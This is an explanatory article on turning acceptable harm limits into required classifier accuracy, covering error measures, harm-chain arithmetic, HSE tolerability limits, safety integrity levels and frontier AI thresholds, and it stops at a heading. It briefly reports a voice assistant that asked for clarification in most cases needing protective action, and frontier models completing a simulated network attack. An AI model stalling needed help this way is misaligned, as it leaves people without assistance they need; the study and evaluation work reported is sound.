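# Deriving required AI accuracy from acceptable rates of harm

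## What an error rate says about harm, and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour, or posts that do and do not break a site's rules. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or running code, makes a similar judgement each time it treats an action as safe. Both make mistakes, and anyone who deploys one has to decide how many are too many. People often settle this by habit, asking for 95% or 99% accuracy because the number sounds high. Safety engineers and medical statisticians instead start from a harm limit, the highest rate of a specific harm that those responsible will accept, and calculate the accuracy this requires.

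### The measures

A classifier that looks for one condition can make two kinds of correct prediction and two kinds of error. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) counted these outcomes for ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, they applied the model to 894 women and flagged every tumour with an estimated probability of malignancy of 10% or more.

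| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (414 of 434, or 95.4%). The remaining 4.6% is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the classifier leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64.3%), which makes the false positive rate 35.7%. Both are calculated from the columns of the table, which group cases by their true status, and nobody knows that status at the time of the decision. A patient who has a result needs the rates calculated from the rows, which group cases by whether the classifier flagged them. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases (414 of 578, or 71.6%), and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged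 cases that are true cases (20 of 316, or 6.3%). Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is 79.4%.

The rows also depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition, which is 48.5% here. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 100 patients and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 50 of them are ill, the test produces on average five misses and five false alarms. If only ten are ill, it produces on average one miss and nine false alarms.

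The effect on a real choice can be enormous. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, one with 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the other with 88% and 86%. Moving to the more sensitive test costs 37.7 extra false positives for each extra true positive in the United States, where about 5% of people carry the infection. In the Ivory Coast, at about 55%, it costs 1.5. (They held both tests' sensitivity and specificity constant across countries, which they admit is artificial.)

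Most classifiers produce a score or a probability, and the system acts when that value is above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A classifier can therefore reach any sensitivity if enough false alarms are allowed, and Korevaar and colleagues call a target for sensitivity alone "usually pointless" for tests of this kind. A threshold on a probability also requires calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the tumours to which a calibrated model gives a 10% probability of malignancy, one in ten is malignant. The women had 23% more malignancies than ADNEX's probabilities implied, so some tumours that fell below a nominal 10% threshold had a real risk above 10%.

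A system may abstain, passing a case to a person or another process instead of deciding it. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. Abstention creates two error rates that are easy to confuse. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested language models on clinical cases, many with evidence missing. One baseline decided 137 of 200 cases and got 32 wrong, which is 16% of all cases but 23% of the cases it decided.

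### From an error to a harm

None of these measures counts harm. A miss does harm only if nobody catches it in time and circumstances then turn out badly. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, point to the same separation in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which keeps a hazardous situation apart from the harm that may follow. Written out for a year of use, the chain is:

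harms per year = decisions per year × share that are hazardous × miss rate × chance that nobody catches the miss × chance that an uncaught miss does harm

The first two factors multiply to the exposure, the number of times a year that the system meets a situation in which an error could cause the harm. The fourth depends on the protection layers, the checks, human or automatic, that can stop an error before it causes harm. With a harm limit in place of the harms per year, the equation gives the largest miss rate allowed:

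allowed miss rate = harm limit ÷ (decisions × share hazardous × chance uncaught × chance of harm)

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and 1% of them involve hazardous cases, giving an exposure of 10,000. Later checks catch half of the hazardous cases it misses, one in ten of the rest causes harm, and those responsible will accept five harms a year. If the system missed every hazardous case, 5,000 would get past the checks and 500 would cause harm. Five is a hundredth of 500, so the system can miss at most 1% of hazardous cases, which means it needs a sensitivity of at least 99%.

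Four classifiers doing this job would compare as follows.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms a year | Accuracy | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0% | 100% | 0 | 99.0% | 500 |
| Classifier B | 90% | 99% | 9,900 | 98.9% | 50 |
| Classifier A | 99% | 95% | 49,500 | 95.0% | 5 |
| Always answers "dangerous" | 100% | 0% | 990,000 | 1.0% | 0 |

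Accuracy ranks the four in exactly the reverse order of safety because it gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, and this example has 99 chances of a false alarm for each chance of a miss. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show formally that choosing the most accurate classifier is the same as minimising expected loss on the assumption that both errors are equally bad. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability), accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers, at more than 50%.

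Haimerl and Reich sampled 30 papers on medical classifiers from 2021 and 2022 and found that only one took into account how serious different errors were. In their simulations, when one type of error was ten times as serious as the other, a threshold tuned as if both were equally serious produced up to 196% more expected risk than the best threshold.

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite mistake. A system that blocks everything does no harm of this kind, but it also does no work. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, reports on a model that came close to this. The model asked for clarification in 73% of the cases that called for a protective step, and it ranked among the three safest of 32 systems with an accuracy of 9%.

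### Where the numbers are weak

Finding the five numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. The chance that a check catches an error has to apply to the errors this classifier makes, because reviewers may well get the same cases wrong. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the misses in the example instead of half, Classifier A causes nine harms a year and exceeds the limit, even though its sensitivity is unchanged.

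The chance of harm is even harder to estimate, because even experts disagree about it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an automated judge and clinicians rated the individual decisions that clinical AI systems made on the way to a diagnosis. The judge rated 50% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference standard, and the clinicians agreed with each other less about harm than about anything else they rated. Such disagreement alone can easily put a harm estimate off by a factor of two. Unsafe decisions also preceded some correct final diagnoses, so counting only wrong diagnoses would miss them.

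AI companies tend to publish figures for only part of the chain. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the exposure is roughly known. OpenAI also scored its new model at 91% compliance with the desired behaviour on a test of more than 1,000 such conversations. The other 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For real traffic, it reported a 65% fall in non-compliant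 answers but not the starting level. The published figures therefore leave out the miss rate in real use and the last two factors in the chain.

Even a perfectly accurate total doesn't show who bears the errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score used on two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any threshold shared by both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. A separate threshold for the 30% group can equalize the false positive rates at about 27%, but it lowers that group's precision from 68.5% to 53.9%. A limit stated per person therefore needs to be checked in each group as well as overall.

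The equation also leaves out harm from correct predictions, because it counts only harm from misses. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. If doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts that the patient will do badly, the patient may do badly because the treatment was withheld, and the model will appear highly accurate.

### A ceiling or a trade-off

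There are two ways to turn a concern about harm into an accuracy requirement. The first, known in machine learning as Neyman–Pearson classification, is to set a maximum acceptable rate for the serious error or harm and choose, among the systems that stay under it, the one that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. The second, known as cost-sensitive learning, is to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, weight the errors accordingly, and choose the system with the lowest weighted total. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) presents these as the field's two approaches to errors that are not equally serious.

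A ceiling on harm and a trade-off between types of error can lead to different choices between the same two systems. Under a ceiling of five harms a year, Classifier A passes and Classifier B, with fifty, fails. Under a trade-off, the choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A has 900 fewer misses than B but raises 39,600 more false alarms, or 44 for each miss avoided. Someone who thinks a miss is more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer A, and everyone else should prefer B.

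Aviation sets upper limits on how often a system may fail. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies such a limit to a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Adjusting the limit for exposure gives a maximum of two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, or a success rate of 99.98%. The software receives twelve images of each sign and needs six detections to confirm it. If errors in the images are independent, the neural network can therefore meet the same limit by detecting the sign in only 90% of images. Industrial safety engineers sort limits of this kind into safety integrity levels, which are bands of allowed failure probability.

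Disease screening often uses a ceiling too, fixing sensitivity and then seeking the best specificity. Korevaar and colleagues note that doctors who rule out a clot in the lung without a scan commonly accept a clot within three months in at most 3% of patients with a negative result, which caps the false omission rate at 3%.

The trade-off comes from medical decision analysis. Surgeons who adopt the 10% threshold for ADNEX, for example, accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer they operate on. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range for the threshold at 5% to 40%, which means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer at 5% and up to one and a half at 40%.

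Van Calster and colleagues think that fixed minimums for sensitivity have no basis in decision theory. They argue that a reasonable-sounding rule such as "at least 90% of cancers" can imply very different thresholds depending on the base rate and the specificity, and so very different views of how much a false alarm matters. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives the standard defence of capping an error rate, that harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify precisely.

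The objection is strongest against a floor chosen by habit. A floor derived from a harm limit already takes the base rate into account, but it still implies a tradeoff between false alarms and harms averted. Choosing A over B averts 45 harms a year and adds 39,600 false alarms, or 880 per harm averted. If each false alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes, that is about 147 hours of work per harm averted, which is little to prevent a death but far too much to prevent a misdirected parcel. For severe harms, it seems better to start with a ceiling on harm, then check whether it is sensible by calculating the work it requires per harm averted.

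### The order of the work

Whichever starting point they choose, the people responsible face the same tasks in roughly this order:

1. Name the harm and set the limit, per person, per use or per period.
2. Estimate the exposure and divide the limit among the parts of the system.
3. Work out the sensitivity that the limit requires, and the specificity that keeps false alarms bearable.
4. Decide which cases the system should leave to people, and how well calibrated its probabilities must be for that.
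5. Test on enough cases that the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the results, lies below the allowed rate.
6. Keep counting errors in use against an error budget, the number allowed in a period, with an agreed response for when it runs out.

Korevaar and colleagues describe how Cohen and colleagues did most of this for sore throats in children. The team wanted a rule, based on signs and symptoms alone, for deciding which children have a streptococcal infection and need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 do. Experts wanted a sensitivity of 80–90%, and at 85% about 30 of those 35 children would get antibiotics. The team also wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children, which left ten for the 65 without the infection and so required a specificity of about 85%. They then tested the existing rules against both figures. One rule exceeded 85% on both, but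 its confidence intervals extended below 85%, and the team rejected it along with the others.

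## Setting the limit on harm

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, name three sources for a limit such as five harms a year, which Classifier A met and Classifier B exceeded. The sources are existing safety standards, the performance of a system already in use, and the views of stakeholders such as experts and users. These can easily give different limits for the same system.

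### Absolute limits

The best-known absolute limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks of death into three regions. Above 1 in 1,000 a year, a risk is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE doesn't usually ask for further action to reduce it.

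Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates the risk must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE thinks that this test and the upper limit on risk would each fail without the other. A limit alone pushes regulators towards worst-case scenarios and disproportionate costs, while weighing costs against benefits alone doesn't limit the risk that one person may have to bear.

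The duty to reduce harm below the limit can matter more than the limit itself. Suppose the harms in the earlier example are deaths, and Classifier A meets its limit with five deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million. If reviewers cost £30 an hour and take ten minutes per case, having them check all million decisions would avert the remaining five deaths and cost about £4.7 million a year more than using A, or about £940,000 per death averted. By HSE's benchmark that is worth doing, so a classifier that exactly meets the limit wouldn't be good enough.

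HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do far better. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. A target of 1 in 1,000 for an AI system would therefore allow about 13 times the farming risk. HSE also calls the figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. The risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues titled their paper on such figures *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

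Aviation regulators cover lesser harms as well as deaths, by tying the allowed probability of a failure to how bad its effects would be. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a collection of limits from many fields posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the American scale:

| Effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
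| Major: discomfort or distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic: many deaths | below 10⁻⁹ |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability a hundredfold. An AI deployer can use the same structure by grading the harms its system could do and allowing the worse ones less often. The aviation probabilities don't transfer directly, because they are set per flight hour and a chatbot can answer far more messages than a fleet flies hours. At one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a given type of fault would cause one every 20 years on average in a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. At one per billion messages, a chatbot that answers a billion messages a day would average one catastrophic failure a day.

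### Comparison with present practice

A deployer can avoid choosing an absolute number by requiring the new system to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, trace one version of this rule to European transport regulation, where the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") forbids a new system to add risk compared with the existing state of the art. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a similar rule for machine learning, which uses either a non-AI system or human performance as the standard. The approach is attractive because if people already live with the present level of harm, it's hard to object to a system that does no more.

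A limit based on human error depends on which humans are used for comparison. Suppose the average radiologist misses 10% of abnormal scans, a chest specialist misses 5%, and an AI system misses 8%. Replacing average radiologists with the system would cut misses by a fifth, but replacing specialists would raise them by 60%. Sometimes the alternative to the system is no timely reading at all. According to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, about 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have waited more than 30 days for a report. Those patients could well be safer with a slightly worse reading today than with a better one in five weeks.

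Nash and colleagues themselves choose a more demanding standard. They propose that an AI system reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist should do no worse than the Royal College of Radiologists' written standards for reporting, which set out what a competent reader should be able to do. The gap between actual and ideal performance matters on the road too. The average crash rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a self-driving car that only matches it is more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. (Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its own crash record with that of human drivers.)

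Actual practice seems the right baseline for deciding whether the system would make people safer. But it is a poor guide to how good the system should be, because a standard based on it would accept all of its current failings.

A standard of "at least as good" also has to specify the type of error. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems reached sensitivities above 99% on chest X-rays, but with specificities of only 28% to 67%. Out of 1,000 normal X-rays, such a system would flag between 330 and 720 as abnormal. It could miss fewer abnormal X-rays than radiologists do and still raise far more false alarms.

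A system that is as accurate as a person on each decision can still cause more harm in total, because if it is far cheaper it will probably make many more decisions. Its errors may also be more alike than those of a thousand different readers, because the same model has the same weaknesses in every hospital that uses it.

Baselines can also move. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers may compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each increase in risk looks small and nobody notices the total. If a company accepts a model up to 10% riskier than its predecessor, five releases can raise the risk by 61% without breaking the rule. Comparing every release with a baseline fixed at one date avoids this.

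### What people say they accept

Surveys tend to find that people demand more of machines than of each other. Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) found this when they asked staff in a radiology department about acceptable error rates, as did Liu and colleagues (2019) and Shariff and colleagues (2021) in surveys about self-driving cars. One reason, according to Shariff and colleagues, is that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that matches the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

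Other survey answers are hard to turn into a limit. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. That gap is about who should make the decision, and it doesn't show what miss rate, if any, would lead the other respondents to support autonomous AI. Experts who do give numbers can disagree widely, as clinicians did over the threshold for ADNEX.

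Public opinion can also override a low measured risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, British regulators consulted the public on licensing adventure activities. They noted in the consultation paper that the historic risk of death was low. Respondents wanted licensing anyway, and it came into force in 1996. HSE's explanation is that people expect very high standards of anyone who takes charge of young people.

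A limit can also be based on the risks people have put up with, instead of on asking them. HSE used this method for accidents that kill many people at once. It derived its rule from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Under the rule, an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The method's weakness is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it.

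Setting the limit strictly by survey answers could lead to more deaths. If people doing a task cause 100 deaths a year and a machine would cause 50, waiting for a machine that causes 10 means 50 avoidable deaths for each year of waiting. But some extra caution is reasonable when a new system's error rate rests on limited testing and its failures may be unfamiliar. Surveys are probably more useful for finding out which harms people mind most, and whether they want a human involved, than for setting the limit itself.

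### How the unit changes the answer

The same risk can look negligible or alarming depending on the unit used to express it. Suppose each use of a system independently has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming the user.

| Uses per person | Risk per user per year | Risk per user over 70 years | Expected harms a year among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1,000 |
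| One a week | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 275 | 52,000 |
| One a day | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 40 | 365,000 |
| Ten a day | 1 in 270 | about 1 in 4 | 3,650,000 |

If the harm is death, someone who uses the system once a year faces a risk at HSE's broadly acceptable level. A daily user's risk is well over the limit for the public, and the risk to someone who uses it ten times a day is over even the limit for workers. To keep a daily user's risk at 1 in a million a year, the risk per use would have to be 1 in 365 million.

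Risktec, a risk consultancy, calculates that 200 scuba dives, 320 rock climbs or 116 hang-gliding flights in a year add up to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A single dive therefore carries a risk of about 1 in 200,000. Few divers would worry about that, but an instructor who dives every working day exceeds HSE's limit for workers.

The limit of five harms in a million decisions is just as ambiguous. If each decision concerns a different person, each person's risk is 1 in 200,000 a year, but if the million decisions concern only 1,000 people, it is 1 in 200.

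The Open University cautions that a one-in-a-million risk estimate is often an upper bound, and that the actual risk may be much lower or even zero. Comparing a system's measured error rate with such a bound therefore makes the system look safer than it should.

Even the total doesn't show whether the harms happen one by one or all at once. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people works out at one expected death per century for a site exactly at the limit. A billion people who each face a one-in-a-million annual risk can expect 1,000 deaths a year between them, even though each person's risk is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE warns that its rule for large accidents may not suit other kinds of risk. Still, one faulty software update can reach every user of an AI service on the same day, so a deployer needs a limit on harm from a single event as well as a limit per person.

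### Who bears the risk

One way to decide whether those 1,000 deaths are acceptable is to see whether the total benefit to all billion users outweighs them. Critics object that a billion small conveniences could then justify any number of deaths, although no single person's convenience matters much next to a life. The usual reply is that people make such trades for themselves. HSE points out that using gas and electricity or travelling by air carries risks of this size or larger, and that electricity prevents many more deaths than it causes. Before anyone knows who will die, the benefits may be worth a one-in-a-million risk to every user.

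That reply works only if the people at risk also benefit and have some choice. Many AI errors affect people who never chose the system, such as job applicants, pedestrians and people who receive an agent's emails. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, which fits the idea that an imposed risk needs more justification. Asking every pedestrian for consent would be impractical, but a deployer can apply the stricter limit to anyone who hasn't given it.

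Consent also means less when patients have no good alternative. UK data protection law gives people a right to opt out of purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and Nash and colleagues conclude that an autonomous X-ray service would have to let patients refuse it. But patients have little choice if refusing means waiting more than 30 days.

A low average risk does little to show that the risk is acceptable when one group gains and another bears it. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from domestic and other gas use in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below HSE's broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk to save money on safety checks. An AI deployer is in much the same position if it cuts its review costs and its customers bear the extra errors.

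Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a diagnostic system misses 0.5% of cases in a group that accounts for 90% of all cases, and 5.5% in the remaining group. The overall miss rate is 1%, so the system meets a 1% limit even though it is eleven times as likely to miss a case in the smaller group. Such differences are a concern for chest X-rays, where Nash and colleagues report that some studies found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups.

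Requiring equal error rates is one response, but a developer could meet that requirement by making the system worse for the larger group, which helps nobody. Groups with equal miss rates can also suffer unequal harm. If dangerous cases are ten times as common in one group, that group suffers ten times as many misses per person.

A better starting point is a ceiling on harm that each group must meet separately. It protects the worst-off group and gives no reason to worsen anyone else's results. It still permits inequality below the ceiling, which egalitarians may object to. The ALARP duty partly addresses this. If collecting more data from the smaller group would reduce its misses at a reasonable cost, the deployer should do so even though the system already meets the ceiling.

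### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires a judgement about acceptable risk but doesn't set a number. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must run a risk management process and reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A provider would struggle to show that its thresholds are appropriate without explaining how they relate to harm.

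These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. They will apply from August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. The duties themselves remain. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

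### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Some of the harms that worry people most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have never happened. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the companies that develop these models agreed to set out the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which specify the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards but not how likely or how large a harm the company would accept.

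A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a framework with this wording at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework doesn't define severe harm.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended expected harm as the basis for thresholds on misuse. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quantify that harm. For each type of cyber attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI assistance. The sum over all types is the extra harm the model causes in a year.

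They compare this sum with $1 billion, a figure from Californian and New York laws. Those laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. That implies a public release would cause roughly $67 billion in extra damage a year.

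All the model's parameters are the authors' illustrative guesses, apart from the starting figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the permitted access could range from about 7.5% down to 0.75%. The authors also acknowledge that the legal figure refers to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk as a matter for further research.

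Many people doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for rare, severe harms, and that numbers can create a false sense of precision. Even *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, which argues for much greater caution about AI, opposes regulation that requires "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company that doesn't state a risk tolerance still operates with one. A rough estimate can also be enough for some decisions. Even with the lowest figure for cybercrime damage, the extra harm from a public release in Anterola and colleagues' model is about $13 billion, far above the benchmark. This result is only partly reassuring, because the check changes only the damage figure and leaves the guesses about attackers as they were.

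Better forecasts might help. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving independent AI forecasting systems read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, and regulators would act when the estimates rose too high. These forecasts would be hard to check against outcomes, though, because the disasters should almost never happen.

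Regulators of toxic chemicals often face the same lack of data and set limits on something they can measure. HSE, for example, limits the concentration of a substance in workplace air by taking the level that appears safe in studies and dividing it by a factor that allows for uncertainty. A capability threshold can work similarly. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar estimates, but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow from crossing it.

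The allowance for uncertainty also applies to ordinary classifiers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for a safety margin to cover assessment errors and failed safeguards. If the true harm in the earlier example could be ten times the estimate, meeting a limit of five harms a year means designing for half a harm a year. This raises the required sensitivity from 99% to 99.9%.

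## Dividing the limit among the parts of a system

A harm limit applies to a whole system, and a classifier is usually only one part of it. Sensors, other software and people can fail too, and some of them can also prevent the classifier's errors from causing harm. Safety engineers have methods for calculating how often each part can fail without the whole system exceeding its limit.

### From an accident rate to a failure probability

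The most common method in chemical plants is layer-of-protection analysis. An analyst takes one accident scenario and estimates how often something sets it off and how likely each layer of protection against it is to fail when needed. The analyst multiplies these figures to get the expected accident rate, then compares that rate with the limit to see how much more protection the plant needs.

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises to a dangerous level 0.5 times a year, and the tank explodes if nothing relieves it. The limit is one explosion in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. An alarm tells an operator to open a valve, but one time in ten the operator fails to do so. That leaves 0.05 explosions a year, which is 500 times the limit, so the plant needs an automatic shutdown as well. The shutdown's allowed failure probability is:

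limit ÷ (hazardous events per year × chance that the other layers fail) = 0.0001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.002

The shutdown is therefore allowed to fail on up to 0.2% of demands, the occasions when it has to act. Engineers often quote the inverse of this figure, the risk reduction factor, which here is 500.

This is the earlier equation for the allowed miss rate, with hazardous events as the exposure and the operator in place of the later checks. If the operator fails half the time instead of one time in ten, the shutdown can be allowed to fail on at most 0.04% of demands.

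One limit may also have to cover several scenarios. If the site has ten such tanks and they share the 10⁻⁴ equally, each gets 10⁻⁵, and each shutdown can fail on at most 0.02% of demands.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to a safety function, a specific protective task such as shutting down a tank before it bursts.

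| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If the shutdown for a single tank can fail on at most 0.2% of demands, it needs SIL 2. If ten tanks share the limit, each shutdown needs SIL 3. The plant needs to specify the probability of failure as well as the level, because a shutdown for a single tank that fails on 0.9% of demands is also SIL 2 but would allow 4.5 times as many explosions as the limit does.

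The probabilities per demand apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly rates apply to functions that have to act more often. The choice of scale depends on how often the function has to act, which may be much less often than the equipment runs. For example, an airbag's computer is on whenever the car is, but it rarely has to fire the airbag. The two scales give similar failure rates at about one demand a year. A function that fails on one in ten yearly demands fails about once in 88,000 hours, or close to 10⁻⁵ per hour.

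Most AI classifiers would fall under the hourly rates, which are very strict. Classifier A, from the example with a million decisions a year, falls short of SIL 1, the lowest level, even though its 1% miss rate for hazardous cases looks like SIL 1. It receives 10,000 hazardous cases a year, so it misses one about every 88 hours, while SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To reach SIL 1, it could miss no more than about 1 in 114,000 hazardous cases.

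Classifier A still meets its own limit of five harms a year, because few of its misses end in harm. The hourly rates make more sense for machinery that can kill someone as soon as its protection fails. For frequent and milder harms, a deployer should probably do the calculation and ignore the levels.

### Splitting a limit between causes

Many systems can cause the same harm in more than one way. Engineers map these ways with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities roughly add, as long as they are small. If several things have to fail together, their probabilities multiply, as long as the failures are independent.

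Suppose Classifier A's system can cause harm through a missed case or through an outage that lets cases pass unscreened. With no screening, it would cause 500 harms a year, so 17.5 hours of outage a year corresponds to one harm. If those responsible assign one of the five harms they allow each year to outages, four remain for misses, and the classifier may miss only 0.8% of hazardous cases. This raises the required sensitivity from 99% to 99.2%, which Classifier A no longer meets.

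The arithmetic sets the total limit but not how to divide it among the parts. It makes sense to give the largest share to the part that is most expensive to improve. For example, if a backup server would cheaply cut outages to two hours a year, the outages would account for only about a tenth of a harm, and the classifier could miss 0.98%.

### A worked case: the aircraft sign detector

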